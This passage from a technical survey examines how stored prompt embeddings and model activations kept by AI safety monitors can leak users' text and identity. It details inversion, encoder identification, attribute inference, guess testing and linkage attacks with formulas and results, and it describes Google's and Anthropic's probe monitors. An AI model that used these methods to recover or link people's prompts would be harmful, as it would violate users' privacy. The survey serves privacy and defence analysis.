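*W* = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ *V*ᵀ*A*.

The inverse in this formula exists only if the leak contains at least as many pairs as there are numbers in each of the victim's vectors. With fewer pairs, the pseudoinverse, a standard generalisation of the inverse, gives the smallest *W* among those that fit the pairs best. A laptop can compute *W* in one step in either case.

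Suppose each vector has two numbers. The victim's encoder maps two leaked texts to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's encoder maps the same texts to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). To map the victim's vectors to the attacker's, *W* must have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A stolen vector (0.6, 0.8), whose text the attacker has never seen, then becomes 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6). The attacker passes this new vector to the inverter.

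Chen and colleagues tested six victim encoders, two of them from OpenAI.

| Leaked pairs | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| None (random vectors) | 7 |
| 1 | about 10 |
| 30 | above 20 |
| 1,000 | 38 to 46, depending on the encoder |
| No alignment needed (the attacker's own vectors) | 54 |

Chen and colleagues describe an attack with one pair as partially successful, but its score of 10 is hardly better than the 7 that random vectors produce. The result for 1,000 pairs is more serious. The attack scored 41 on both of OpenAI's encoders, while vec2text stayed below 20 on the encoders where they trained it with equally little data. The inverter scored only 54 even on vectors from its own encoder, so a stronger inverter could probably raise all of these scores.

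The leaked pairs and the test texts came from the same collection of web pages, and the attack scored much lower in a test without that match. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, repeated the attack with 1,000 pairs from web pages but tested it on search-engine passages and medical abstracts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the score dropped from 41 to 15 on the passages and 14 on the abstracts. Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, but a decline is plausible because a conversion fitted to one kind of text may not fit another.

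The prompt-vector pairs most likely to leak from a monitor are also the most useful to an attacker. If engineers keep a thousand recent prompts beside their vectors for debugging, those pairs come from the same users and encoder as the rest of the store. A thief could use them to attack older vectors whose prompts the service has deleted, so deleting most of the text gives much less protection if a small sample remains.

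### Querying the encoder without leaked pairs

Other attacks need no leaked text, but they must query the encoder. ZSInvert, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the trained inverter with an ordinary language model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) summarises the method. The language model starts writing from an open-ended prompt. As it adds words, the attacker embeds the candidate texts and keeps those closest to the stolen vector. The model then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the best candidate, still guided by cosine similarity. The same program works on any encoder the attacker can query, so attacking a different encoder requires no new training. ZSInvert recovers the key content of a text but does not reliably recover its wording.

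Zero2Text, the attack by Kim and colleagues, combines this kind of search with ALGEN's alignment. The attacker has a small language model and a local encoder, which costs nothing to query. At each step the language model proposes up to a thousand ways to continue the text. The attacker embeds them all locally, sends only the most promising to the victim's encoder, and uses the answers to learn how to convert local vectors into the victim's. The conversion is

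*W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *A*ᵀ*V*,

where *A* and *V* now hold the local and the victim's vectors for all the texts queried so far, and *I* is the identity matrix. This runs in the opposite direction to ALGEN's conversion. The small constant λ, 0.1 in the experiments, makes the inverse exist even after very few queries. Statisticians call the method ridge regression.

With *W*, the attacker can estimate where the victim's encoder would place the unsent candidates. Each candidate's score combines its probability under the language model with its estimated similarity to the stolen vector. The similarity counts for more as the conversion becomes more accurate. The attacker keeps the ten best partial texts for the next step and sends fewer queries each time.

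Zero2Text scored a Rouge-L of 26 against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on both search-engine passages and medical abstracts, and ALGEN scored 14 on both. Vec2text scored below 9, but Kim and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 pairs rather than the millions it was designed for, so the comparison does not measure what a well-prepared attacker could recover.

One of the original texts explained that BACnet is a communication protocol for building automation, used mainly in that industry and in heating and ventilation. Zero2Text's reconstruction included BACnet and building automation, omitted heating and ventilation, and added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in its industry. The added claim sounds as plausible as the rest, so an attacker cannot assume the user wrote every detail of a reconstruction.

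Zero2Text needed an average of 2,180 queries per text. These were mostly short, totaling about 13,900 tokens per text, which would have cost about 0.14 cents at OpenAI's 2023 prices. Reconstructing a million prompts would then cost about $1,400 but take more than two billion queries. A limit on queries per customer would therefore hinder such an attack much more than the price does, though it would not protect a few prompts that the attacker particularly wants.

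### Finding out which encoder a system uses

The attacker in Kim and colleagues' study must know where to send queries, even though they call the victim's encoder unknown. An operator might try to keep secret the name of the commercial encoder it uses, but Raelijohn and colleagues found that an outsider can often identify the encoder from search results, without seeing any vectors.

Their attacker sends questions to a search system built on public documents and sees only which documents come back, not their order or similarity scores. The attacker has the same documents and a list of candidate encoders, and runs the same search with each candidate. If the victim's system returns the set *S* and a candidate returns the set *T*, their overlap is

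*J* = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|,

the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. A value below 1 means that the candidate returned something different, so the attacker crosses it off.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders, treating each in turn as the victim. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 machine-written questions could each rule out every wrong candidate. With five documents, 4,547 could. Unusual inputs worked more often. All 11 strings of random letters ruled out every wrong candidate, as did all 11 instructions and all 11 questions about the system itself. In a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, the language model generally refused to respond to random letters, but the system still displayed the documents.

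Discarding documents below a minimum similarity reduces the leak. At a threshold of 0.6, only 194 of the machine-written questions still worked, and none of the odd inputs did. The threshold had no effect on search quality for one encoder, but for another it reduced the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 2%.

The attack works only if the victim's encoder is on the list and the attacker has the documents. A monitor that only blocks or allows prompts reveals much less than a search system, and Raelijohn and colleagues did not test one. They tested something closer to a tool that lets partners search a shared library of attacks. Someone who has stolen the vectors can also rule out many encoders by counting the numbers in each vector. Once the attacker knows the encoder is commercial, keeping its name secret gives no protection, because anyone can buy access to it.

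Cutting off access to the encoder later may not help either, because an attacker could already have copied it. Raelijohn and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Tamber and colleagues trained a local copy of a commercial encoder using only its public interface. The copy kept most of the original's search performance.

### Translating vectors with no pairs and no queries

If an operator trained its own encoder, never let outsiders query it, and never stored text beside the vectors, a thief would have only the vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an attack called vec2vec for this situation. They assume that the attacker knows the language of the texts and has another encoder for comparison.

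Vec2vec learns to translate the stolen vectors into the vectors that the attacker's encoder would have produced for the same texts. The attacker embeds a large collection of unrelated public texts and trains a network on the two piles of vectors. No text needs to appear in both. The training rewards the network for four things:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones in the target space, according to a model trained to tell them apart.
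- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector passed through the network without changing spaces should come out unchanged.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

The last three rules keep the network from producing realistic vectors that are unrelated to the originals. When Jha and colleagues removed either the similarity rule or the rule about translating there and back, the network no longer matched any vectors correctly.

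vec2vec was tested on every pair of five text encoders. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space was the one for the same text. Between 82% and 100% were correct. Some pairs were easy because three of the encoders are based on the same language model, BERT, and their vectors could nearly always be matched without translation. For encoders based on different models, untranslated vectors matched no better than chance, but vec2vec still got at least 82% right. On hospital records, a kind of text absent from its training data, it got between 1% and 60% right for these harder pairs.

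Matching a vector does not reveal its text, so Jha and colleagues also measured what an attacker could learn from the translations.

For tweets, they chose the closest of 19 topic labels. The chosen label was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as with vectors taken directly from the attacker's encoder. The translation therefore lost little, and the crude method of choosing a topic was the main limit on accuracy.

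For each hospital record, they picked the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the encoders had different ancestors, at least one of the ten was right for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. An attacker with the correct encoder would have reached 76% to 100%. Keeping the encoder private therefore gave real but incomplete protection here.

Finally, they ran ZSInvert on translated vectors of 50 company emails. They used a language model to judge whether the output revealed any information about each email, however slight, and it did for as many as 80% of the emails with the best combinations of encoders. One email asked someone to approve an expense report, and the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement. Another listed trades for a man called John, and the output mentioned John and future transactions. Some reconstructions recovered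 names, dates and financial details, but they were far from the exact recovery that a trained inverter achieves.

### How many vectors a thief needs

Jha and colleagues normally used a set of a million vectors from each encoder. The attacker can generate one of these sets at will, so only the number of stolen vectors limits the attack. The researchers varied that number for one combination of encoders.

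| Stolen vectors | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

Vec2vec is also slow, and its training can fail, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *Mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) achieves the same kind of translation with much simpler mathematics. The method sorts each set of vectors, the stolen one and the attacker's own, into about twenty clusters and measures how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. Suppose that in the stolen set, clusters A and B have a similarity of 0.8, A and C of 0.3, and B and C of 0.1. In the attacker's set, Y and Z have 0.8, X and Z have 0.3, and X and Y have 0.1. Only one matching fits, with A as Z, B as Y and C as X. The attacker repeats the clustering thirty times, uses the matched clusters to find a rotation from one space to the other,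 and then refines the rotation by matching individual vectors.

Dar used about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, and 96% to 100% of the program's matches were correct. It ran in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. A store with a vector for every prompt would soon hold more than 26,000, but a library of a few thousand known attack prompts would be smaller, which may give it some protection against this method.

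Both experiments gave the attacker an advantage because the two sets of texts, though different, came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. A real attacker would have to guess what sort of text the stolen vectors represent and find similar public text. For chatbot prompts that may not be hard, since researchers have published large collections of them.

### Do all encoders share a geometry?

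Vec2vec can work only if different encoders arrange texts in much the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the internal representations of AI models become more alike as the models grow, even when one model learns from text and another from images. Jha and colleagues go further and argue that models trained on the same kind of data for the same goal develop representations so alike that a program can learn to translate between them without matched examples.

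Several papers from 2026 challenge the broader hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures rise with model size even when the models have not become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. They found that models also agree on which items connect the collection as a whole, but confirmed that models agree much less on exact distances.

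Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that the original test was too easy because it used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a set that small, two models may give an item the same nearest neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When the set was expanded to 15 million items, the overlap between a picture's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Image and text models agreed on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

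These results are less reassuring for the owner of a vector store than they may seem, because they mostly compare image models with text models, whereas a thief needs only two text encoders to agree. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between models of the same kind held steady as the collection grew. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) aligned images with text without any matched pairs, though only roughly. On average, 15% of the candidates ranked closer than the true match, compared with 50% for guessing. Vec2vec did little better than guessing on that task.

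The general hypothesis is therefore in doubt, but Dar's near-perfect matches strongly support the narrower claim about text encoders. The main gap is that all five encoders in those tests were public models built for similar purposes. When Jha and colleagues included CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions together, correct matches fell to between 0% and 72%. An unusual private encoder might also resist translation, but its owner could not assume so without testing it, because a monitor works only if the encoder places similar texts close together, and the attack exploits that arrangement.

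### What each attack requires

The scores below come from different texts and encoders, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little. "One" in the fourth column means the attack works on a single stolen vector.

| Attack | Queries to the encoder | Leaked text-vector pairs | Stolen vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inverter, Elaasar and Lopes | Millions for training, more for each text | None | One | 47.4% of short health instructions recovered exactly |
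| ZSInvert | Many for each text | None | One | Key content, wording unreliable |
| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | About 2,180 for each text | None | One | Rouge-L of 26 on an OpenAI encoder |
| Surrogate encoder, Huang and colleagues | None | 8,000 | One | Rouge-L of 22 on an OpenAI encoder; age, sex and disease from hospital notes |
| ALGEN, Chen and colleagues | None | 1,000 | One | Rouge-L of 41 on OpenAI encoders, about 14 if the pairs come from another kind of text |
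| vec2vec, Jha and colleagues | None | None | 50,000 or more | Topics, some diseases, fragments of emails |
| mini-vec2vec, Dar | None | None | About 26,000 | 96% to 100% of vectors matched; text recovery not tested |
| Encoder identification, Raelijohn and colleagues | None, only searches | None | None | The encoder's name, if it is on the attacker's list |

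## Inferring sensitive attributes and identity without the text

An attacker who cannot reconstruct a prompt from its embedding may still learn who wrote it or which illness it mentions, check a guess about its text, or recognise that one person wrote two prompts. Answering a yes-or-no question about a prompt takes far less information than reproducing its wording, so an embedding can lose most of the wording and still contain the one fact that the user wanted to hide.

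### Predicting a fact from a vector

In attribute inference, the attacker deduces a fact about the text or its writer from the embedding alone. Suppose the attacker wants to know which users have diabetes. They collect public posts by people who say they have it and by people who don't, embed the posts with the victim's encoder, and train a classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. Then they run the classifier on the stolen vectors. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes

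*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *v* + *b*))),

where *v* is the vector, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for posts by people with diabetes. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), *w* = (5, −1, 2) and *b* = −0.2, the sum is 2 and *p* is 0.88.

Engineers build a misuse classifier in the same way, with "misuse" as the label. An attacker can use any label they can find examples of, such as political views or home region, although the classifier will work only if people's prompts hint at it. For some attributes the attacker doesn't need labelled examples, as Jha and colleagues showed when they matched hospital records to disease names.

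The accuracy of such an attack means little without a baseline. If 5% of users have diabetes, a program that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without using the vectors. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues that attribute inference in general should be judged by how much the stored data improves on a guess from population frequencies.

### Early experiments on authorship and training data

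In 2020, Song and Raghunathan tested attribute inference by trying to identify a sentence's author from its embedding. They took sentences by 100 to 800 book authors and gave the attacker only 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each. The attacker used a linear classifier to predict who wrote other sentences, and a prediction counted as correct if the right author was among the top five guesses. As a baseline, they trained a neural network on the text of the same labelled sentences.

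The embeddings outperformed the plain text in every setting. Song and Raghunathan trained the best encoders to place neighbouring sentences close together, and these encoders identified authors 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. Neighbouring sentences in a book nearly always have the same author, so an encoder trained this way also learns something about style, even though that isn't the goal of the training. Many current encoders are similarly trained on pairs of related texts.

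They also tested membership inference, which asks whether a particular text was in the encoder's training data. They measured the attacker's success as the share of training texts it correctly flagged minus the share of other texts it wrongly flagged. This score stayed below 0.1 for pairs of neighbouring sentences, close to guessing, but reached 0.3 for whole books full of rare words. Tragoudaras and colleagues studied the same question in popular sentence encoders in 2025 and concluded that an attacker could recover some sensitive information from the encoders' training data. This risk is separate from the risk to stored vectors, and it matters mainly to a company that trains its own encoder on users' prompts.

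### What recent classifiers recover

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied vectors that a hospital's summarisation system might pass to a monitoring or audit tool. They fed clinical notes to an eight-billion-parameter language model and kept two vectors for each note, one from the last token of the prompt and one averaged over all its tokens. They trained simple classifiers on these vectors to predict each patient's recorded gender and race, using equal numbers from each group so that guessing would score 50% for gender and 20% for the five race categories. These are the approximate results before any attempt to hide the attributes.

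| Recorded attribute | Guessing | Last token's vector | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 77% | 99.7% |
| Race | 20% | 23% | 32% |

The gender result is not very surprising, because clinical notes usually refer to the patient as "he" or "she" many times, and the average probably preserved that information. The notes seldom mention race outright, so the classifier presumably relied on indirect hints such as diagnoses and social history. A classifier that counted words in the doctors' own summaries did about as well, at 33%. The vectors therefore seem to reveal roughly what a reader could have worked out from the text, so a company that stored vectors to keep people from reading the text probably did little to protect this information.

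The two columns differ even though both vectors came from the same model and the same note. An auditor who tested only the last token's vector would have missed most of the leak in the averaged vector, the kind most encoders produce.

These results come from long medical notes, and a one-line prompt usually contains fewer hints about its writer. None of these experiments tried to predict political views.

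### Checking a guess against the log

Someone who suspects what a person wrote can test the suspicion by embedding the suspected text with the same encoder and looking for a matching vector in the store. Anderson and colleagues studied this kind of test in 2025, and Raelijohn and colleagues list it among the attacks that become possible once an outsider knows which encoder a system uses.

Suppose an employer obtains 50,000 vectors from the AI assistant that its warehouse staff use, without any text or names. The managers think that somebody is organising a union, so they write ten sentences that this person might have typed and embed them. Comparing ten vectors with 50,000 takes 500,000 similarity calculations, which a laptop finishes in about a second. The similarities in this example are invented:

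- For eight of the sentences, the closest stored vector has a similarity between 0.58 and 0.84. Ordinary questions about pay and contracts could explain that.
- For "Can I be fired for starting a union?", the closest has 0.95. Somebody probably asked something very similar.
- For "How do I start a union at a warehouse?", the closest has 1.000. Somebody almost certainly typed that sentence.

The employer would first compare some unrelated sentences with the log, because what counts as high similarity varies between encoders. The whole test requires no training and costs a fraction of a cent.

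Guess testing also works on long texts, which inverters reconstruct poorly. Testing a guess takes one embedding, whatever its length. An encoder gives the same text the same vector, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hosted services, so a correct guess of 3,000 words matches as well as a correct guess of ten. If a text exceeds the encoder's limit, the guess only has to match the part the encoder processed.

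The match is also precise. Replacing one token out of 300 barely moves an averaged embedding, but the shift is far larger than the rounding error of a 32-bit number, which is less than one part in ten million. An exact vector can therefore distinguish a document from a version with one word changed. Slightly altering the vector might hide that difference, but the vector would still identify the document, because the two versions have almost the same embedding. An employer with a confidential report could check whether anyone had pasted it into the assistant, even if they had edited a few lines.

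The main protection is that people phrase things unpredictably. A guess about a long personal message will almost never be exact, and if the monitor embeds the prompt together with earlier turns of the conversation, the attacker has to guess those as well. Guess testing is most dangerous for pasted documents, stock questions and sentences the attacker knows except for one or two details. If the attacker knows that a prompt reads "Is it safe to take X with Y?" and has a list of 1,000 drugs, there are a million possible sentences. Embedding them all, at about 20 tokens each, would cost about two dollars at OpenAI's 2023 prices. A six-digit staff number in an otherwise known sentence is equally exposed.

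### Tying one person's prompts together

Linkage means showing that two stored records come from the same person or the same text. Identical prompts are easy to link because they produce identical vectors. But people also return to the same projects, illnesses and hobbies, and tend to reuse the same phrasing, so different prompts from one person tend to lie closer together than prompts from different people. An attacker who knows who wrote one prompt can guess who wrote the prompts near it.

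Pham, Sheils and colleagues measured how well this works on real conversations in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (September 2026). They were interested in proxy services, which pass a user's prompts to an AI company without the user's name or internet address. The company can still read the prompts and compare them with those of its registered customers. The main attacks used only embeddings, so someone who stole only the vectors could run them too.

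The team used two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models, about 172,500 of them from 25,000 users after filtering. SWE-Chat contains about 4,000 conversations between 146 software developers and coding agents. Both collections had been stripped of the personal details that software could detect, and the team also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names from the developers' prompts. They embedded the user's side of each conversation with Google's Gemini Embedding 2. The attacker knew who had written the older conversations and had to identify who wrote the most recent quarter of them.

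In the simplest attack, the attacker finds the known conversation whose vector is closest to that of the anonymous conversation and names its author. The attacker can also decline to answer, which is important because some anonymous users have no known conversations. Pham and colleagues set the threshold for answering so that the attacker wrongly matched at least one conversation for no more than 10% of these users.

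| Collection | Known users in the anonymous traffic | Users with at least one conversation correctly identified | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Chat | about 30 | 50% to 75% | 5% or less |
| WildChat | about 500 to 1,500 | up to about 10% | 1% or less |

In one case the attacker linked two WildChat conversations five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates.

The developers were easier to identify because there were far fewer of them to choose from and each had written nearly four times as many conversations. Many had probably also worked on the same software for months, so the attacker may have been recognising the project as much as the person. The WildChat result is a better guide to a general chatbot, and the attack makes many mistakes there. If the anonymous traffic came from 1,000 known users and 1,000 strangers, the attacker would correctly identify a conversation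 from at most about 100 of the known users and wrongly match about 100 of the strangers, so at most about half of the matches would be correct. Such matches are too unreliable to prove who wrote a conversation, but they are enough to give an investigator leads.

The table counts a user as identified if the attack succeeds on any one of their conversations, so their other conversations may stay anonymous. To see whether an attacker could find the rest, Pham and colleagues grouped the anonymous conversations by similarity, without using any names. For each conversation, they measured the share of its group that came from the same author and the share of that author's conversations that were in the group. They then averaged each measure and combined the two averages as in token F1. The scores were about 0.45 to 0.6 for the developers and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for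 simple baselines.

Rewriting the prompts first did little to prevent identification. Putting every prompt into the same formal style made no meaningful difference, and neither did replacing names and organisations with placeholders and removing quirks such as emoji. A third method replaced words at random until the text was unintelligible, and the attack still identified 40% to 50% of the developers. The subject of a conversation evidently identifies people even after their style is removed. The attack was less accurate on older data, though still much better than guessing, so deleting vectors sooner gives some protection against linkage.

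### What account numbers and timestamps add

If each vector is stored with an account number, an attacker doesn't have to infer which prompts came from the same person. Sorting by account number groups each person's prompts without error, even if the number is a random code that nobody can trace to a name. If one of those prompts reveals who the user is, the attacker knows who wrote the rest.

Grouping prompts by user also makes attribute inference stronger. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes an attack that combines weak clues from a person's posts to infer attributes such as age, income, occupation and location. The attack works on text, but weak clues from vectors can be combined in the same way. Suppose 5% of users have a certain illness, and they send a certain kind of prompt 1.5 times as often as other people. One such prompt raises the probability of illness from 5% to about 7%. Ten independent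 ones multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to 75%. One person's prompts are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a classifier that is nearly useless on one vector can still be informative when applied to a person's whole history.

A company might replace the account numbers every few months to limit this. Pham and colleagues came close to testing that idea when they matched conversations from one period with people known from an earlier one. New numbers would have protected most WildChat users but at most half of the developers.

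Timestamps let the attacker use outside knowledge. If the employer's 50,000 vectors cover a month, they average about 70 an hour, so a manager who saw an employee using the assistant during a ten-minute period would have about a dozen vectors to consider. Timestamps also show when someone sleeps and works, which suggests a time zone. Encryption does not necessarily hide such details. The search system in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the user's precise query, but its operator still sees the user's identity, the session, and the length and timing of each message.

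### What a working monitor has to reveal

The fact that a user asks about explosives is itself a sensitive attribute. If a monitor can infer it from a stored embedding, so can anyone else who has the embedding and a similar classifier. A designer can make the embedding reveal less about other things, but it must still contain some information about explosives to help detect questions about them.

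Hua and colleagues' search system has the same limit. Users send a randomised code that the operator uses to work out roughly where to look. The randomness makes it hard to distinguish two queries that differ only in a small detail, but queries on different topics have to stay distinguishable because they need different documents. Hiding the topic as well would require encrypted calculations over the whole collection, which would take much more computation.

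The flag also exposes people who did nothing wrong. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a real request for help with explosives, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it flags 95 real requests and about 1,000 harmless ones from people such as chemistry students and novelists. A thief who ran the same classifier on the stolen embeddings would get the same list.

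How much other information a vector must reveal depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A filter can remove an attribute with little loss of detection accuracy only if detection doesn't rely on that attribute.

| Attribute | Can a filter remove it without harming detection? | When the monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Usually | To recognise a banned user with a new account |
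| Writer's gender or race | Usually | Rarely, though harassment monitors need to know which group a prompt attacks |
| Names and home region | Usually | To detect stalking or threats against a particular person or place |
| Age | Often | To protect children |
| Health | Only in part | To detect self-harm or drug misuse |
| Politics and religion | Only in part | To detect extremism or election manipulation |
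| Subject of the misuse | No | Always |

The best evidence for this table concerns writing style. Song and Raghunathan trained encoders to hide authorship, which made their attack about 80% less effective and barely changed scores on four text classification tests. Training encoders to hide the words of a sentence lowered those scores more. None of the four tests measured misuse detection, so a designer would have to repeat the experiment with the monitor's own classifier.

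Removing one attribute from an embedding may leave others in place. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that, among five encoders for brain scans, those that made it easiest to link two scans of the same person were not always the ones that revealed the person's sex most clearly. Text may behave differently, but this result gives a monitor's designer reason to test linkage and each sensitive attribute separately. Related subjects can also reveal a removed attribute. For example, after a filter removes gender from a vector, the vector may still show that the user asked about her pregnancy.

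## Monitors that keep a model's internal activations

Some safety monitors reuse the activations that a language model already computes as it reads a prompt and writes a response, so they need no separate encoder and add almost no computation. Google and Anthropic have both built such monitors for their commercial models. A company that discards the activations after scoring them keeps much less information about a prompt than an embedding contains, but one that logs them keeps far more.

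### Probes at Google and Anthropic

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. The simplest type, a linear probe, gives each token a score *z*, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector for that token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes use the vectors from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work led to probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

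A probe must combine the scores of all the tokens into one decision, and averaging works badly when a harmful request is buried in a long prompt. In DeepMind's tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks hidden among long stretches of code. Another probe, which took weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and used the highest, missed 3%. Overall, this second probe judged the prompts nearly as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

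Anthropic uses a probe as the first of two filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025, without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries.

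### Scoring activations without storing them

Neither company's method requires a record of past activations. Anthropic's probe keeps a running average of its token scores,

*m*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁,

which starts at zero. With α = 0.5 and token scores of 0, 4, 4 and −2, the average goes 0, 2, 3, 0.5. The monitor raises an alarm if the average ever passes the threshold. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the system has to remember only one number between tokens. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe that gives some tokens more weight than others can also work through a prompt without storing earlier activations.

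Activations are more likely to accumulate during training. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk so that engineers can try new probe designs without rerunning Gemini. Their training data included samples of real users' prompts with personal details removed, so files like these can hold activations from real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to recompute the activations each time, because their probe uses every layer and the files would be enormous. Recomputing avoids storing activations but requires keeping the training text. Anthropic's training text was synthetic, so keeping it is much less of a privacy problem.

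A pooled embedding is a single vector for the whole prompt, while a language model computes one for every token at every layer. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. For a 300-token prompt, with 16 bits per number, a monitor could store any of the following:

| Stored record | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 1 | 2 bytes |
| Embedding from a separate encoder | 1,536 | 3 kilobytes |
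| Last token's vector, one layer | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| All tokens' vectors, one layer | 1.2 million | 2.5 megabytes |
| All tokens' vectors, all layers | 39 million | 79 megabytes |

A million prompts would fill 79 terabytes in the last format, so a company would probably log full activations only for selected prompts, such as those it had flagged.

### Four ways to recover a prompt

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who obtains activations can recover the prompt. One attacker it considers is an outside auditor who is allowed to inspect activations for safety checks and secretly saves them. All the attacks use every token's vector at one layer. The first two also require the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

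- **Embedding recovery** starts with blank input vectors and runs them through the model's first layers. It adjusts them until the result matches the stolen activations, then picks the vocabulary token closest to each input vector. The adjustments become unstable in deep layers.
- **Token basis selection** builds each input vector from a fixed set of about 4,000 building blocks and adjusts only their proportions. This keeps the search stable in deeper layers.
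- **Replication** is for an attacker without the weights. The attacker works out which open model the target descends from, trains a copy to produce similar activations, and runs token basis selection on the copy.
- **Generation** trains a separate language model to translate activations into text. The attacker needs activations for texts of their own but no weights.

Dong and colleagues ran the first two attacks on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, using the 32-layer model Llama-2-7B.

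| Layer | Attack | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 53% | 88 |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 6% | 88 |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 48% | 83 |
| 16 | Token basis selection | 32% | 69 |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 27% | 75 |
| 32 | Token basis selection | 4% | 56 |

Deeper layers generally revealed fewer tokens, but even the last layer revealed more than half of them. Depth therefore gives prompts little protection when a monitor takes activations from the middle of the model, as DeepMind's does.

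Length gave little protection either. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 of 87. Vec2text reached 84 on OpenAI embeddings, but for texts of only about 81 tokens. This makes sense because a longer prompt produces more activation vectors, while an encoder compresses a text of any length into one vector. With a model specialised in programming, Dong and colleagues recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection word for word. Many errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which would hide very little from a reader.

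Attackers without the weights recovered less of the prompts, but still a lot. The replication attack scored an F1 of 31 to 43 on mental health questions, depending on how much the target model differed from the open model it was derived from. The generation attack reached about 82 on prompts of around a thousand tokens after training on only 9,500 general examples, whereas vec2text's inverters trained on millions. It failed on programming questions, which differed too much from its training data.

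Dong and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much a released result can depend on one person's data. They capped extreme values in the middle layer's activations, added noise, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. At an epsilon of 5,000, which is far too high to give a meaningful guarantee, the model answered multiple-choice exam questions slightly less accurately, and the generation attack worked as well as before. With more noise, the model became nearly useless before the attack did. The token basis selection attack failed even at the lowest noise level, so testing only that attack would have made the defence look much better than it was.

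In this experiment, the whole model had to keep working with the noisy activations. Monitoring is less demanding because it requires only the probe's score, which might remain usable with more noise. A designer would have to measure that with the actual probe.

### Why different prompts leave different activations

The success of these attacks raises the question of whether a model discards any of its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts never produce the same vector at the last token, a property called injectivity.

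The proof covers the usual type of model, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and components that are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. It also assumes that the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution and that training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps, the small adjustments that reduce a model's errors.

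Take two different prompts *s* and *s*′, and let *r*(*s*; θ) be the final vector for *s* when the model has weights θ. Define

*h*(θ) = |*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)|².

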